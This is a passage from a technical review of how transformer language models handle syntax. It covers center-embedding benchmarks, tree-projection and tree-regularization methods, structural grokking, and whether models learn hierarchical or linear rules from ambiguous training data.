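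The widening doesn't require a change of strategy either. Suppose a model weighs two kinds of evidence when it matches a noun to a verb. Let $s$ be the support that the structure gives the right match, and $b$ the pull of plausibility, which helps in plausible sentences and hurts in implausible ones. If the two add up as log-odds, the chances of a correct answer are

$$P_{\text{plausible}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+b)}}, \qquad P_{\text{implausible}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-b)}}.$$

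If $b$ stays at 0.9, the model gets 99% of plausible and 95% of implausible sentences right with strong structural support ($s = 3.9$), and 82% and 43% with weak support ($s = 0.6$). Claude's scores on easy questions were similar, at 99% and 95% at depth 1 and 81% and 43% at depth 6. A constant pull from plausibility is therefore enough to produce the growth in Claude's gap from 4 to 38 percentage points.

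This toy model doesn't fit perfectly. Claude's scores imply a $b$ of about 0.3 at depth 2, 0.5 at depth 3 and between 0.8 and 0.9 at depths 4 and 5, and estimates from scores near 100% are unreliable. Still, they don't show the effect of plausibility growing steadily from depth 1 to depth 6. The structural support clearly weakens. This could be because a parser makes more errors in longer sentences, or because the model was only counting positions and miscounted. CenterBench can't distinguish these explanations.

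The two sets of sentences also differ in more than plausibility. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they changed how often the words occur together, but reply that co-occurrence is a large part of what makes a sentence plausible. This is fair here, since both are cues other than structure. The verbs are a bigger concern, because "took food orders from" is longer than "chased" and harder to pick out of a string of five or six verbs. Some of the 27.6-point gap may also come from the scoring. The researchers report a full check by hand only for the plausible half, where they corrected about 1% of the scores, mostly on action questions where the model had left out part of the answer. Longer verbs leave more room for such errors.

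Another problem is that the implausible sentences contain a misleading association as well as lacking a helpful one, because the noun that normally goes with each verb appears in the same sentence. In one example, the bicycle "orbited" the ambulance and the ambulance "cycled around" the train. Gemini, with thinking turned on, answered that the bicycle cycled around, and in its written reasoning it appealed to what made sense. But the researchers swapped the verbs in a way that usually puts the verb that suits a noun right after the correct one, so a model that miscounted by one would have given the same answer.

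A third set of sentences would help, using neutral verbs like "saw" and "followed" that suit every noun equally, as in HANS. If a model did about as well on neutral sentences as on plausible ones, its poor scores on implausible sentences would come mainly from misleading associations. If it did much worse on neutral sentences, its success on plausible ones would depend on helpful associations. One could also give a model the nouns and verbs of a plausible sentence in random order and ask the same questions, to see how often it can guess correctly from the words alone.

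### Comparing people and models

CenterBench includes a pilot study with 24 volunteers, which used one plausible and one implausible sentence at each depth from 1 to 4. Three people answered six questions about each sentence. They scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% on the plausible sentences at depths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each score comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, which is probably why depth 4 looks easier than depth 3. Plausibility helped people at depths 2 and 4, hurt them at depth 3 and made no difference at depth 1. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this with the steady trend in the models, but a sample this small could easily hide the same trend in people.

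In October 2025, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant published a larger comparison, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They tested people and 31 models on seven difficult constructions, including center-embedding at depth 2. Each person saw one sentence, one word at a time at two words per second, and then had five seconds to answer a question about it. The models first got example questions, none of which used the constructions being tested.

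| | Accuracy at depth 2 |
|---|---|
| People | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% |
| Llama-3.2, 90 billion parameters | 88% |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | 79% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 20% |

These scores are with reasoning off, except for GPT-5 and o3, whose reasoning can't be turned off and was set to low effort. More effort made no difference to those two models' scores, but a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters rose from 25% to 86% when it could reason first.

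Claude got only about half of CenterBench's questions on plausible sentences right at depth 6. The results differ partly because the depths and models differ, and partly because the questions do. Amouyal and colleagues always asked about the deepest clause. For "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the question was "Who did the student like?" The answer is in the unbroken string "the teacher that the student liked", which a model can interpret without working out who called whom or who sat. So the 98% score shows that the surrounding clauses no longer confuse the best models, but it doesn't show that those models can match every verb to its subject.

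People did so badly partly because they couldn't reread. A transformer keeps every earlier word available. Lappin cites Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen's argument that this near-perfect access explains why language models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks, and Lampinen's results fit that account. The account also implies that a model can beat people on nested sentences without knowing grammar better, and perhaps without processing the sentences in the same way.

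Models match humans less well on judgments of grammaticality. Wang found in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical center-embedded sentences from ungrammatical ones by surprisal, but did not reproduce native speakers' categorical judgments. Surprisal is continuous, so even a model that had learned the rule would probably not show a sharp boundary.

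The strongest models had more trouble with sentences that are easy to misread. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on four kinds of these sentences and 93.7% on the other three constructions. One example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The expected answer is no, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran", though the sentence doesn't rule out that he was hunting that deer. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested sentences mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while easily misread sentences require a reader to discard an interpretation. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score on sentences like the deer example from 32% to 87%.

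## Measuring how tree-like a transformer's computation is

A model's answers about nested sentences can't show how it arrived at them. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a way to measure the computation itself. Without using a probe, the method finds the binary tree that best approximates how a transformer builds its representation of a sentence, and scores how much better that tree fits than others do.

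### Comparing a phrase in and out of context

The idea comes from neural networks with a tree built into them. Such a network starts with one vector per word and repeatedly combines two neighboring constituents into a larger one. If the constituent $p$ consists of a left part $p_l$ and a right part $p_r$, its vector is

$$g(p) = h\bigl(g(p_l),\, g(p_r)\bigr),$$

where $h$ is a small network that does the same job at every node. For "red apples fell", the network combines "red" with "apples" and then combines the result with "fell". It finishes the vector for "red apples" before "fell" plays any part, so that vector would be the same in "she bought red apples". A transformer has no such restriction, since any layer can mix information from "fell" into "apples". If the vector for "red apples" hardly depends on the rest of the sentence anyway, the transformer is handling that phrase much as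 a tree network would.

To measure this, Murty and colleagues run the transformer on the whole sentence $S$ and add up the final vectors of the words in a span $p$, which gives $v_p^S$. They then run it again with a mask that stops the words in the span from attending to anything outside it, and add up the vectors again to get $\tilde v_p$. The span's contextual-invariance score is the cosine distance between the two:

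$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,p) = 1 - \frac{v_p^S \cdot \tilde v_p}{\lVert v_p^S\rVert\,\lVert \tilde v_p\rVert}.$$

A low score means that the context makes little difference. The method computes the score for every span and enters it in a chart, a table with one cell per span. The total for a tree $T$ is the sum over its constituents, and the tree projection is the tree with the lowest total:

$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} \mathrm{SCI}(S,p), \qquad \hat T(S) = \arg\min_T\, \mathrm{SCI}(S,T).$$

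A 20-word sentence has only 210 spans, and a standard parsing algorithm can use the chart to find the best tree without trying every possible one. The tree score then compares the best tree with the average over random trees, for all sentences in a dataset $D$:

$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \in D}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_T\,\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) - \mathrm{SCI}(S,\hat T(S))\Bigr).$$

Suppose that in "red apples fell" the distance is 0.10 for "red apples" and 0.40 for "apples fell". Only two trees are possible, and each contains one of these phrases. Both trees also contain the three single words and the whole sentence, so their distances cancel out of the tree score. The projection is the tree with "red apples", because its distance is smaller. The average over the two trees is 0.25, so the tree score is $0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$.

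The subtraction gives a score of zero to a transformer that processes each word independently. Without it, that transformer would look perfectly tree-like, because every span would have a distance of zero and every tree would fit. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better fit, because the score measures the contrast between the best tree and the others. If both distances doubled, to 0.20 and 0.80, the tree score would double to 0.30, even though "red apples" would depend *more* on its context than before. The score also can't be negative, since the lowest of several totals is never above their average, and even random distances would give a positive score.

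### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the paper connects these totals to tree networks. Let $g_\phi$ be a tree network with adjustable weights $\phi$, and let $d$ be the cosine distance. Then

$$\min_{\phi,\,T}\ \sum_{S \in D}\ \sum_{p \in T(S)} d\bigl(g_\phi(p),\, v_p^S\bigr)\ \le\ \sum_{S \in D}\ \min_{T(S)}\, \mathrm{SCI}\bigl(S,T(S)\bigr).$$

The left side is the smallest error that any tree network could achieve in imitating the transformer, with any choice of trees. Finding it directly would require searching over trees and weights together, which is infeasible, but the right side can be computed from the chart alone.

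The proof uses a tree network that outputs the masked vector $\tilde v_p$ for every span. Its error on each span is the span's distance, so its total error equals the right side, and the best tree network can't do worse. A low total therefore guarantees that some tree network closely approximates the transformer, but such a network may exist even when the total is high, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. The two sides are equal if each masked vector is also the best single substitute for the span's vectors across all the sentences that contain it. Murty and colleagues found this condition approximately true on two of their three datasets.

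The proof puts no limit on the size of the tree network, so for a finite set of sentences, the network could store a separate vector for every phrase. A close fit therefore shows that phrase vectors depend little on context, but not that the transformer has a general rule for building "the keys to the cabinet" out of "the keys" and "to the cabinet".

### Three tasks with trees in them

Murty and colleagues trained small encoder-decoder transformers on three datasets. The encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and the decoder writes the output.

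| Dataset | Input | Output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Sentences generated by a grammar, such as "A cookie was blessed" | A logical formula for the sentence's meaning | 24,115 |
| M-PCFGSET | Nested list operations, such as "reverse" and "shift", followed by the list items | The resulting list | 65,734 |
| GeoQuery | Questions such as "What is the population density of Wyoming?" | A logical formula for the question | 434 |

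The encoders had two, four or six layers. The decoder always had two layers, so that most of the sentence processing would happen in the encoder, where the researchers measured it. They dropped the six-layer GeoQuery model because it overfitted, which left eight encoders.

The tree score rose over training in seven of the eight cases, the exception being the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the projected trees also moved closer to the gold trees (the reference parses), as measured by bracketing F1. This metric combines the share of projected constituents that are correct with the share of correct constituents that the projection finds. The accuracy of a supervised probe trained to write out the gold parse leveled off early instead of changing gradually, and on M-PCFGSET the probe recovered worse trees than the projections did.

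The final agreement looks less impressive next to simple baselines. These are the F1 scores for the best checkpoint on each dataset:

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Always right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Always left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |

A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the second, and so on, as in "[a [cookie [was blessed]]]". A program that draws this kind of tree for every input ties with the projections on COGS and clearly beats them on the other two datasets. The encoders did become more tree-like, and their trees became more correct on two datasets, but on M-PCFGSET the trees were still wrong about half the time.

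The tree score helped predict compositional generalization, the ability to handle familiar words in combinations that the training data lack. COGS and GeoQuery come with tests of this ability. Murty and colleagues trained the four-layer model five times on each dataset, saved copies throughout training, and ranked the copies by their accuracy on these tests. Both the tree score and the agreement with gold trees predicted this ranking better than accuracy on ordinary test examples did. Murty and colleagues left out M-PCFGSET because ordinary accuracy predicted generalization perfectly there.

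On COGS, some of this correlation may reflect training time. The tree score and generalization accuracy both rise during training, and any measure that keeps rising after ordinary accuracy levels off will rank later copies higher. Training time explains less on GeoQuery, where the four-layer encoder was the only one whose tree score did not rise overall. But GeoQuery has only 434 training questions, and a correlation across copies of a model doesn't show that the tree structure causes the generalization. A later study used tree scores to predict which models would eventually learn a hierarchical rule.

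### Training on masked words instead

All three tasks require an output that depends on the input's nesting. To execute nested list operations or write a formula for a sentence, a model must somehow determine what applies to what. The tree structure might therefore come from the task rather than from reading language. To test this, Murty and colleagues used the COGS and GeoQuery inputs alone to train encoders to predict masked words, with 15% of the tokens hidden.

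This time the trees did not approach gold syntax in any of the five encoders. According to the paper's text, the tree score rose in three encoders (both on GeoQuery and one of the three on COGS), but according to the figure caption it rose in only two. Murty and colleagues conclude that transformers trained this way do not learn tree-structured computations, at least with so little data.

This result should count at least as much as the positive ones in judging what language models compute, because predicting words is much closer to how they learn than producing formulas is. The same architecture, given the same sentences, moved towards the right trees when it had to produce a formula but not when it had to fill in missing words. That fits the shortcut view well, since nearby words and parts of speech may be enough to guess most missing words.

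The limit on data is serious, though. BERT trained on billions of words, and a model may not need structure to predict words in a few hundred questions about US geography. Sentences generated from a grammar may be a poor test too, since almost any noun could fill a gap in them. The researchers may also have set up the measure differently for the two kinds of model. They report tuning one of its settings to match gold trees for the encoder-decoder models, but don't say whether they did the same for the masked-word encoders.

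### Other ways to get a high score

The setting in question is the layer at which the mask begins. If the mask applies from the first layer, $\tilde v_p$ contains no information from outside the span. Murty and colleagues found that starting it later often gave much better parses. They chose the starting layer by agreement with the gold trees, so the method is unsupervised in principle but not quite in these experiments. The theorem also applies less well when the mask starts later, because the lower layers can bring in information from the surrounding words before the mask applies. A span then no longer has a single context-free vector for a tree network to reproduce.

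The search is also approximate. Murty and colleagues could have found the lowest total exactly, but they used a greedy procedure that picks the best split of the whole sentence, then the best split of each part, and never revisits a split. This can fail even on three words. If "fell" had a distance of 0.45 and "red" had 0.05 in "red apples fell", the greedy step would compare "red apples" plus "fell" (0.55) with "red" plus "apples fell" (0.45) and choose the second, although the first tree has the lower total. The program also estimates the average over random trees from one random split at each node of the chosen tree. In the original example, a single run would give either 0 or 0.30, averaging 0.15 over many runs. This noise should mostly disappear over a large dataset. The greedy errors probably make the trees look worse than they are, so they don't explain the positive results.

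Local mixing is a more worrying alternative. A transformer could mix a little information from the adjacent words into each word's vector, by a fixed rule that has nothing to do with phrases. Masking a span would then remove one neighbor's contribution at each inner edge, meaning each edge of the span that lies inside the sentence. Suppose each inner edge adds 0.1 to the distance. A four-word sentence has five binary trees. Three of them contain two multi-word phrases with one inner edge each, for a total of 0.2. The other two each contain the middle pair of words, which has two inner edges, and a three-word phrase, which has one, for a total of 0.3. The average is 0.24, which is 0.04 above the lowest total, so this transformer gets a tree score of 0.04 without representing any syntax.

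If each word instead took in only the word *after* it, masking would affect a span only at its right edge. The right-branching tree consists of spans that run to the end of the sentence, so its total would be lowest for every sentence. On COGS, such a model would score 75.2 for agreement with gold syntax, almost exactly what the real encoders scored. The real encoders may be doing much more than this, but their score doesn't distinguish them from such a model. On M-PCFGSET and GeoQuery, the projected trees agreed with the gold trees less well than right-branching trees do, so they can't all have been right-branching.

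Murty and colleagues added a little noise to one word's initial vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight encoders, noise from a word in the same projected constituent had a larger effect than noise from a word outside it at the same distance. When they drew the constituents from random trees, the difference disappeared. Mixing that depends only on distance would not produce this pattern, but mixing in one direction still could, because two words at the same distance from a third lie on opposite sides of it.

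Trees extracted from neural networks can be biased towards one direction of branching. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, showed that a popular extraction algorithm could produce only some of the possible trees and strongly favored right-branching ones, which made models look better at English syntax than they were. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, devised a test for this bias that works with any extraction method. They reversed the word order of the training corpus, which turns right-branching trees into left-branching ones, then trained a second model on the reversed text and compared the scores of the trees extracted from each model. An unbiased method should score about equally well on both.

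One parsing method scored 35.8 on English with BERT, the same as always drawing a right-branching tree, and 19.5 on reversed English. With random numbers in place of the model's output, the same parsing algorithm still scored 26.1 on English and 15.4 on reversed English. Tree projection's search treats left and right alike, so it shouldn't have a bias toward right-branching trees, but the encoder's vectors might. Training encoders on reversed COGS would be an easy way to test whether their trees follow the syntax or just favor one branching direction.

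Even a sound tree score shows only which words a phrase's vector depends on. The transformer's attention need not look like a tree. The two words in "red apples" could attend to each other in any pattern across several layers, and the phrase's vector would still be largely invariant to context as long as little information came in from outside the phrase. The score also uses only the final vectors, so it doesn't show that small phrases form before large ones, which is part of composition. Some context dependence is also correct, since pronouns, idioms and ambiguous words need it.

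### Training a model towards trees

Tree projection suits encoders that process text in both directions. Most language models process text from left to right, so a word's vector never depends on later words, and any span that starts at the beginning of the sentence is perfectly invariant. A left-branching tree consists of exactly these spans, so an exact search would return it for every sentence.

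Next-word prediction also works against invariance. To give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model needs information from "keys" in its final vector at "cabinet", so its representation of "the cabinet" can't be independent of the words outside that phrase.

Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, reworked the idea for left-to-right models and turned it into a training method. They take the vectors of a few attention heads in one layer and scale them to length 1. The vector $h_j$ at the last word of a span from $i$ to $j$ stands for the span, and $h_{i-1}$ stands for what came before. Let $\mathrm{orth}(x,y) = x - (x\cdot y)\,y$ be the part of $x$ that doesn't lie along $y$. Its length is 0 when the vectors are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles. The independence score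 of the span is

$$\mathrm{SCIN}(i,j) = \lVert \mathrm{orth}(h_j, h_{i-1})\rVert + \lVert \mathrm{orth}(h_{j+1}, h_j)\rVert.$$

Unlike the earlier score, this one is high when the span is independent of its context. An automatic parser supplies a tree for each training sentence. If it splits a constituent after word $p$, the method compares that split with every possible split $q$:

$$s(q) = \mathrm{SCIN}(i,q) + \mathrm{SCIN}(q+1,j), \qquad \ell_{i,j} = \log\sum_{q=i}^{j-1} e^{s(q)} - s(p).$$

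Training adds the sum of these losses over all constituents to the ordinary next-word loss. For example, "Red apples fell" has two possible splits. If they score equally, the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the correct split scores higher by 1, the loss falls to about 0.31. Training therefore pushes the selected heads to keep constituents separate from their surroundings. The trained model has a standard transformer architecture and needs no parser when it runs.

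Nandi and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on 42 million tokens of parsed news text and applied the extra loss to two of the eight heads in layer 12. They gave a second model random trees as a control.

| Model | BLiMP | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| With trees from the parser | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| With random trees | 73.4 | 71.8 |

The gain on SyntaxGym depends on having the right trees. Almost half of the smaller gain on BLiMP also appears with random trees, so part of it isn't due to syntax. The regularized model beat the ordinary model's best SyntaxGym score with half the training text. On small models trained to turn statements into questions, average accuracy on the hard test sentences rose from 42.1% to 99.6%.

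These gains are also evidence that ordinary training doesn't teach a small language model to compute the trees well, since supplying them would otherwise help little. Nandi and colleagues compare the models more directly. In the regularized model, the average independence score was 1.29 for constituents and 0.98 for other spans, while in the ordinary model it was 0.66 and 0.65. By this measure, the ordinary model hardly distinguished phrases from arbitrary strings of words, although it still got 72% of BLiMP right. It may represent phrases in other heads, or in a form that doesn't involve right angles.

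The regularized model's layers also show how a model could use a tree to predict the next word. The researchers extracted trees from the same heads at every layer. Agreement with the parser was nearly random in layer 1, rose steadily to 95.2 in layer 12, and fell back to nearly random by layer 16. The training signal applied only at layer 12, so the model learned on its own to build the tree gradually in the layers below. After layer 12, the model seems to use the tree to predict a word and then discard the tree, so a measure based only on the final vectors would miss it.

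The benefit was smaller for a pretrained model. Further training of the 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared Llama with the extra loss raised its BLiMP score by 1.2 points and its SyntaxGym score by 1.6, compared with further training without the loss. Nandi and colleagues suspect that a model is hard to change once it has learned to work without explicit structure. Sheared Llama may also have had less room to improve, since its SyntaxGym score was already 80.7 before the extra training.

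They also fine-tuned Sheared Llama on MNLI, the inference dataset from which BERT learned the word-overlap shortcut. On MoNLI, which tests inferences with negation ("The man does not own a mammal" implies "The man does not own a dog"), ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 50.3% to 1.9%, while fine-tuning with tree regularization reduced it only to 43.5%. So tree regularization can stop a model from picking up a shortcut, though in this case it didn't teach the model to answer correctly.

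### Larger models

Tree projections appear to have been used only on small networks so far, partly because the method needs a masked run for every span, or about 200 runs for a 20-word sentence. The closest substitute is a measure that takes less compute, which *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) applies to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It links each token to the earlier token whose vector is nearest, which produces a tree for every layer, and then calculates the share of connected pieces of that tree that cover an unbroken stretch of text. In Llama 3.1 8B, this share rises up to the middle layers and then falls, much as in the regularized model, and shuffling the text lowers it. In copies of OLMo2 7B saved during training, small pieces appear earlier than larger ones.

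This doesn't show that small phrases combine into larger ones, because the measure gives its highest possible value even to a chain that reflects only word order, with each token linked to the one before it. The measure also never removes the context, so it doesn't test whether a phrase's vector depends on the words outside the phrase.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested whether larger models still benefit from being given parse trees. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on text that included the parse as extra tokens. At 500 million parameters, the parse raised the BLiMP score from 72.3 to 82.8. At 1 billion, the best model with the parse still did better on grammar, but on 11 other tasks it averaged about the same as a model given meaningless filler tokens instead, to roughly match the extra computation. At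 100 million, parse tokens in random order still produced more than half of the SyntaxGym gain but none of the BLiMP gain. So models without the parse were still missing something about grammar that a parser could supply, but the other tasks barely required it.

Another approach is to build a language model that is itself a tree network and compare it with transformers. The model in *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) merges neighboring vectors step by step, using trees that are fixed by position and don't follow the phrases of each sentence. On simple children's stories, it predicted the next token about as well as the best transformers when it could see up to about eight tokens, but it fell behind deep transformers as the context grew to 32. Das and colleagues caution that better training might close the gap. For short stretches of simple text, at least, a bottom-up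 computation loses very little even when its trees don't match the sentence's phrases, so good prediction at that range isn't evidence that a transformer has found the right trees.

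## Which rule a transformer learns when its data fit two

A model can have a high tree score and still choose its verbs by position, because the score doesn't show how the model uses its phrases. An adaptation of Crain and Nakayama's test for children tests more directly which rule a network uses. Researchers train the network on sentences that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, then test it on a separate generalization set, where the two rules give different answers. They call a learner's tendency to adopt one kind of rule over another its inductive bias.

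### Two tasks with two rules each

Question formation is the children's task with "do" and "does" in place of "is". The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary (helper verb) to the front, and the linear rule moves the sentence's first auxiliary. In tense reinflection, the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. "Smiled" has the same form after "zebra" and "zebras", so it doesn't show whether the present-tense verb should be "smiles" or "smile". Under the hierarchical rule the verb agrees with its subject, and under the linear rule it agrees with the most recent noun.

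| Sentences | Input | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, training | My walrus does move the dogs that do wait | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | The same |
| Questions, generalization set | My walrus who doesn't sing does move | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Tenses, training | My zebra behind the peacock smiled | My zebra behind the peacock smiles | The same |
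| Tenses, generalization set | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles | My zebra behind the peacocks smile |

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated the versions of both tasks that most later studies use. Each input ends with a marker indicating whether the network should transform the sentence or copy it unchanged. In the question task, the sentences to transform never have a relative clause on the subject, but some of the sentences to copy do. The training data therefore include sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", but never the corresponding questions.

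McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, because networks often get other words wrong. The first word is enough to tell the two rules apart when it is one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, as it was more than 98% of the time for most of their networks. For tenses, the usual score is the share of sentences whose main verb has the right form.

A high score rules out the linear rule in the table, but not every linear rule. For example, "move the first auxiliary that doesn't directly follow 'who' or 'that'" also produces the right walrus questions. So researchers who say that a high-scoring network follows the hierarchical rule are claiming slightly more than these sentences can establish.

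### From tree networks to transformers

McCoy and colleagues tested LSTMs and other recurrent networks and found that almost any design choice could change the rule a network learned. On the first word of the question, LSTMs had median scores of 1% to 5%, depending on the type of attention. A GRU, a similar network, scored 78% with one type of attention, 17% with another and 1% with none. Scores for one design also ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

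Part of the difference between LSTMs and GRUs seems to come from how easily they can count. An LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, so it can easily count words and track positions, while a GRU's stay between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues put a similar limit on an LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from a GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

Only one design generalized hierarchically on both tasks, a network that combined words in the order given by the correct parse tree. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, report that it scored 99% on questions. Ordinary networks did not generalize this way even when the phrases in their input were marked, and neither did an LSTM variant designed to build its own implicit tree, which scored 5%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner that has only text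 may need syntactic structure in its architecture to generalize as people do.

A standard transformer has no such structure, so by this reasoning it should learn the linear rules. In 2021 Jackson Petty and Robert Frank found that transformers with one to three layers did so ("Transformers Generalize Linearly"). In 2022 Aaron Mueller and others found the same for transformers trained only on such tasks, but not for transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. One of their tasks was turning active sentences into passive ones, where the linear rule moves the second noun to the front and the hierarchical rule moves the object. DuSell and Cotterell report that three pretrained models (T5, mT5 and BART) moved the object every time, and a fourth, mBART, did so 80% of the time.

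These results show that pretrained transformers can generalize hierarchically, but they are weaker evidence about inductive bias. The pretraining text almost certainly contains questions and passives that only the hierarchical rule explains, so these models had evidence that the others lacked. Some of the tests are also easy to pass without pretraining. On German questions, mBART scored 82%, while small transformers that DuSell and Cotterell trained from scratch averaged 87%.

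### Structural grokking

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy no longer improves on held-out sentences of the kinds seen in training. Murty and colleagues trained well past that point, for 300,000 steps, using transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and ten seeds at each depth.

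At the best model depth for each task, average accuracy on the generalization set was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tenses when training would normally have stopped. By the end of training it had reached about 90% for questions and nearly 80% for tenses, and several individual runs were almost perfect. The models had answered familiar sentences correctly all along, so accuracy on those sentences did not reflect the improvement. Murty and colleagues named this delayed shift structural grokking, after the "grokking" seen in small networks trained on arithmetic, which begin to solve new problems long after they have fitted the training examples. A third task, matching brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep, showed the same delay on bracket arrangements missing from the training data.

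Most seeds eventually passed 80% on the generalization set at intermediate depths, but the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did. Depth may be another reason for the earlier failures, since Petty and Frank used at most three layers and Mueller and colleagues used either very few layers or twelve.

To find out what distinguished the successful models, Murty and colleagues tracted three internal properties during training. The weights grew and attention concentrated on fewer words in models of every depth, so neither change could explain why only some depths succeeded. The third property, the tree score, was highest at the depth that generalized best.

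All the models learned roughly correct trees, but only some learned the hierarchical rule. At every depth, the projected trees moved towards the correct parses during training and came to match or beat trees that always branch to the right. A model could group the words of "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" correctly and still move "doesn't" to the front because it comes before "does". SPINN likewise failed on HANS even though its input included the correct parse.

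The evidence linking tree scores to generalization is only suggestive. Murty and colleagues plotted the scores for only three depths per task, and models of different depths also differ in many other ways. The models also process text from left to right, which makes their tree scores harder to interpret.

### Predicting the input as well as the output

Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective, apparently without anyone remarking on it at the time. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, point out that the earlier studies used sequence-to-sequence training, in which the network learns to predict only the output, while Murty and colleagues trained language models, which learn to predict every word. Take the input "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", followed by a full stop, the marker and the question. That makes 21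 tokens $s_1, \dots, s_{21}$, and the language model's loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Sequence-to-sequence training keeps only the terms from $i = 12$ to $21$, which cover the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including English and German questions, passives and tenses. Only language modeling consistently led to hierarchical generalization. One alternative used the same kind of left-to-right transformer and omitted only the loss on the input, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference.

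A plausible reason is that predicting the input requires some grammar. A network can better predict the second auxiliary in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" if it represents that "newts" still lacks its verb. A network trained only on outputs receives the full sentence before it produces anything, so it can copy that auxiliary without representing its link to "newts".

Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on work by Amy Perfors and others on how children might learn grammar. They wrote grammars that generate the training sentences either as trees or word by word from left to right, and compared how probable each grammar $G$ is given the data $D$:

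$$\log P(G \mid D) = \log P(D \mid G) + \log P(G) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right favors grammars that fit the sentences closely, and the second favors simpler grammars. A tree grammar can describe noun phrases once and reuse the description for subjects and objects, while a left-to-right grammar has to repeat it for each position. The tree grammar was usually more probable, and transformers usually generalized hierarchically. In one case the left-to-right grammar was more probable, and there the transformers failed to generalize hierarchically. That case is the most persuasive part of the argument because the account predicts the failure. The comparison still depends on which grammars the researchers chose to write down, and it does not describe how training would find the simpler one.

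### Two rules in one network

The mixed view predicts that a single network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both by removing attention heads from a trained model (pruning) and keeping a subset chosen to follow one rule. They found one subnetwork that generalized hierarchically and another that generalized linearly. Both remained throughout training, even when the full model behaved almost entirely according to one rule.

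In another of their experiments, the linear subnetwork disappeared when they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. This makes it less likely that a search through many subsets of heads can find a subnetwork for nearly any rule, much as a flexible probe can learn nearly any label. A search that could do so should still have found the linear subnetwork.

On this account, a model that shows structural grokking may have a subnetwork for the hierarchical rule long before its outputs follow that rule. The subnetwork's contribution to the output changes later in training. Training on ambiguous data never favors removing the subnetwork for either rule, because both produce the right answers.

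### Center-embedded sentences and unstable runs

The sentences that the network only copies determine which rule it learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer language models on the question task, varying the sentences to copy but not the questions, with 50 seeds per dataset. When there were no sentences to copy, or only sentences with the relative clause at the end, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the sentences to copy were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule. All the models got every familiar question right.

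Experiments on tense gave a similar result. When only 5% of the training sentences had a center-embedded clause, most training runs did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are here". When the share approached 50%, most runs succeeded. Even the center-embedded sentences fit both rules, because the noun inside the clause always matched the subject in number.

Qin and colleagues explain this by efficiency. If the subject nearly always comes right before its verb, neighboring words are enough to predict the verb. When clauses of varying length separate the subject from the verb, neighboring words become unreliable, and a single rule based on structure covers all the cases. In the question task, the models needed this structure only for statements but then applied it to questions too. The finding also bears on the debate about children, since it suggests that a learner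 could acquire the right question rule from sentences that are not questions. Qin and colleagues note that David Lightfoot made a related argument about children in 1989.

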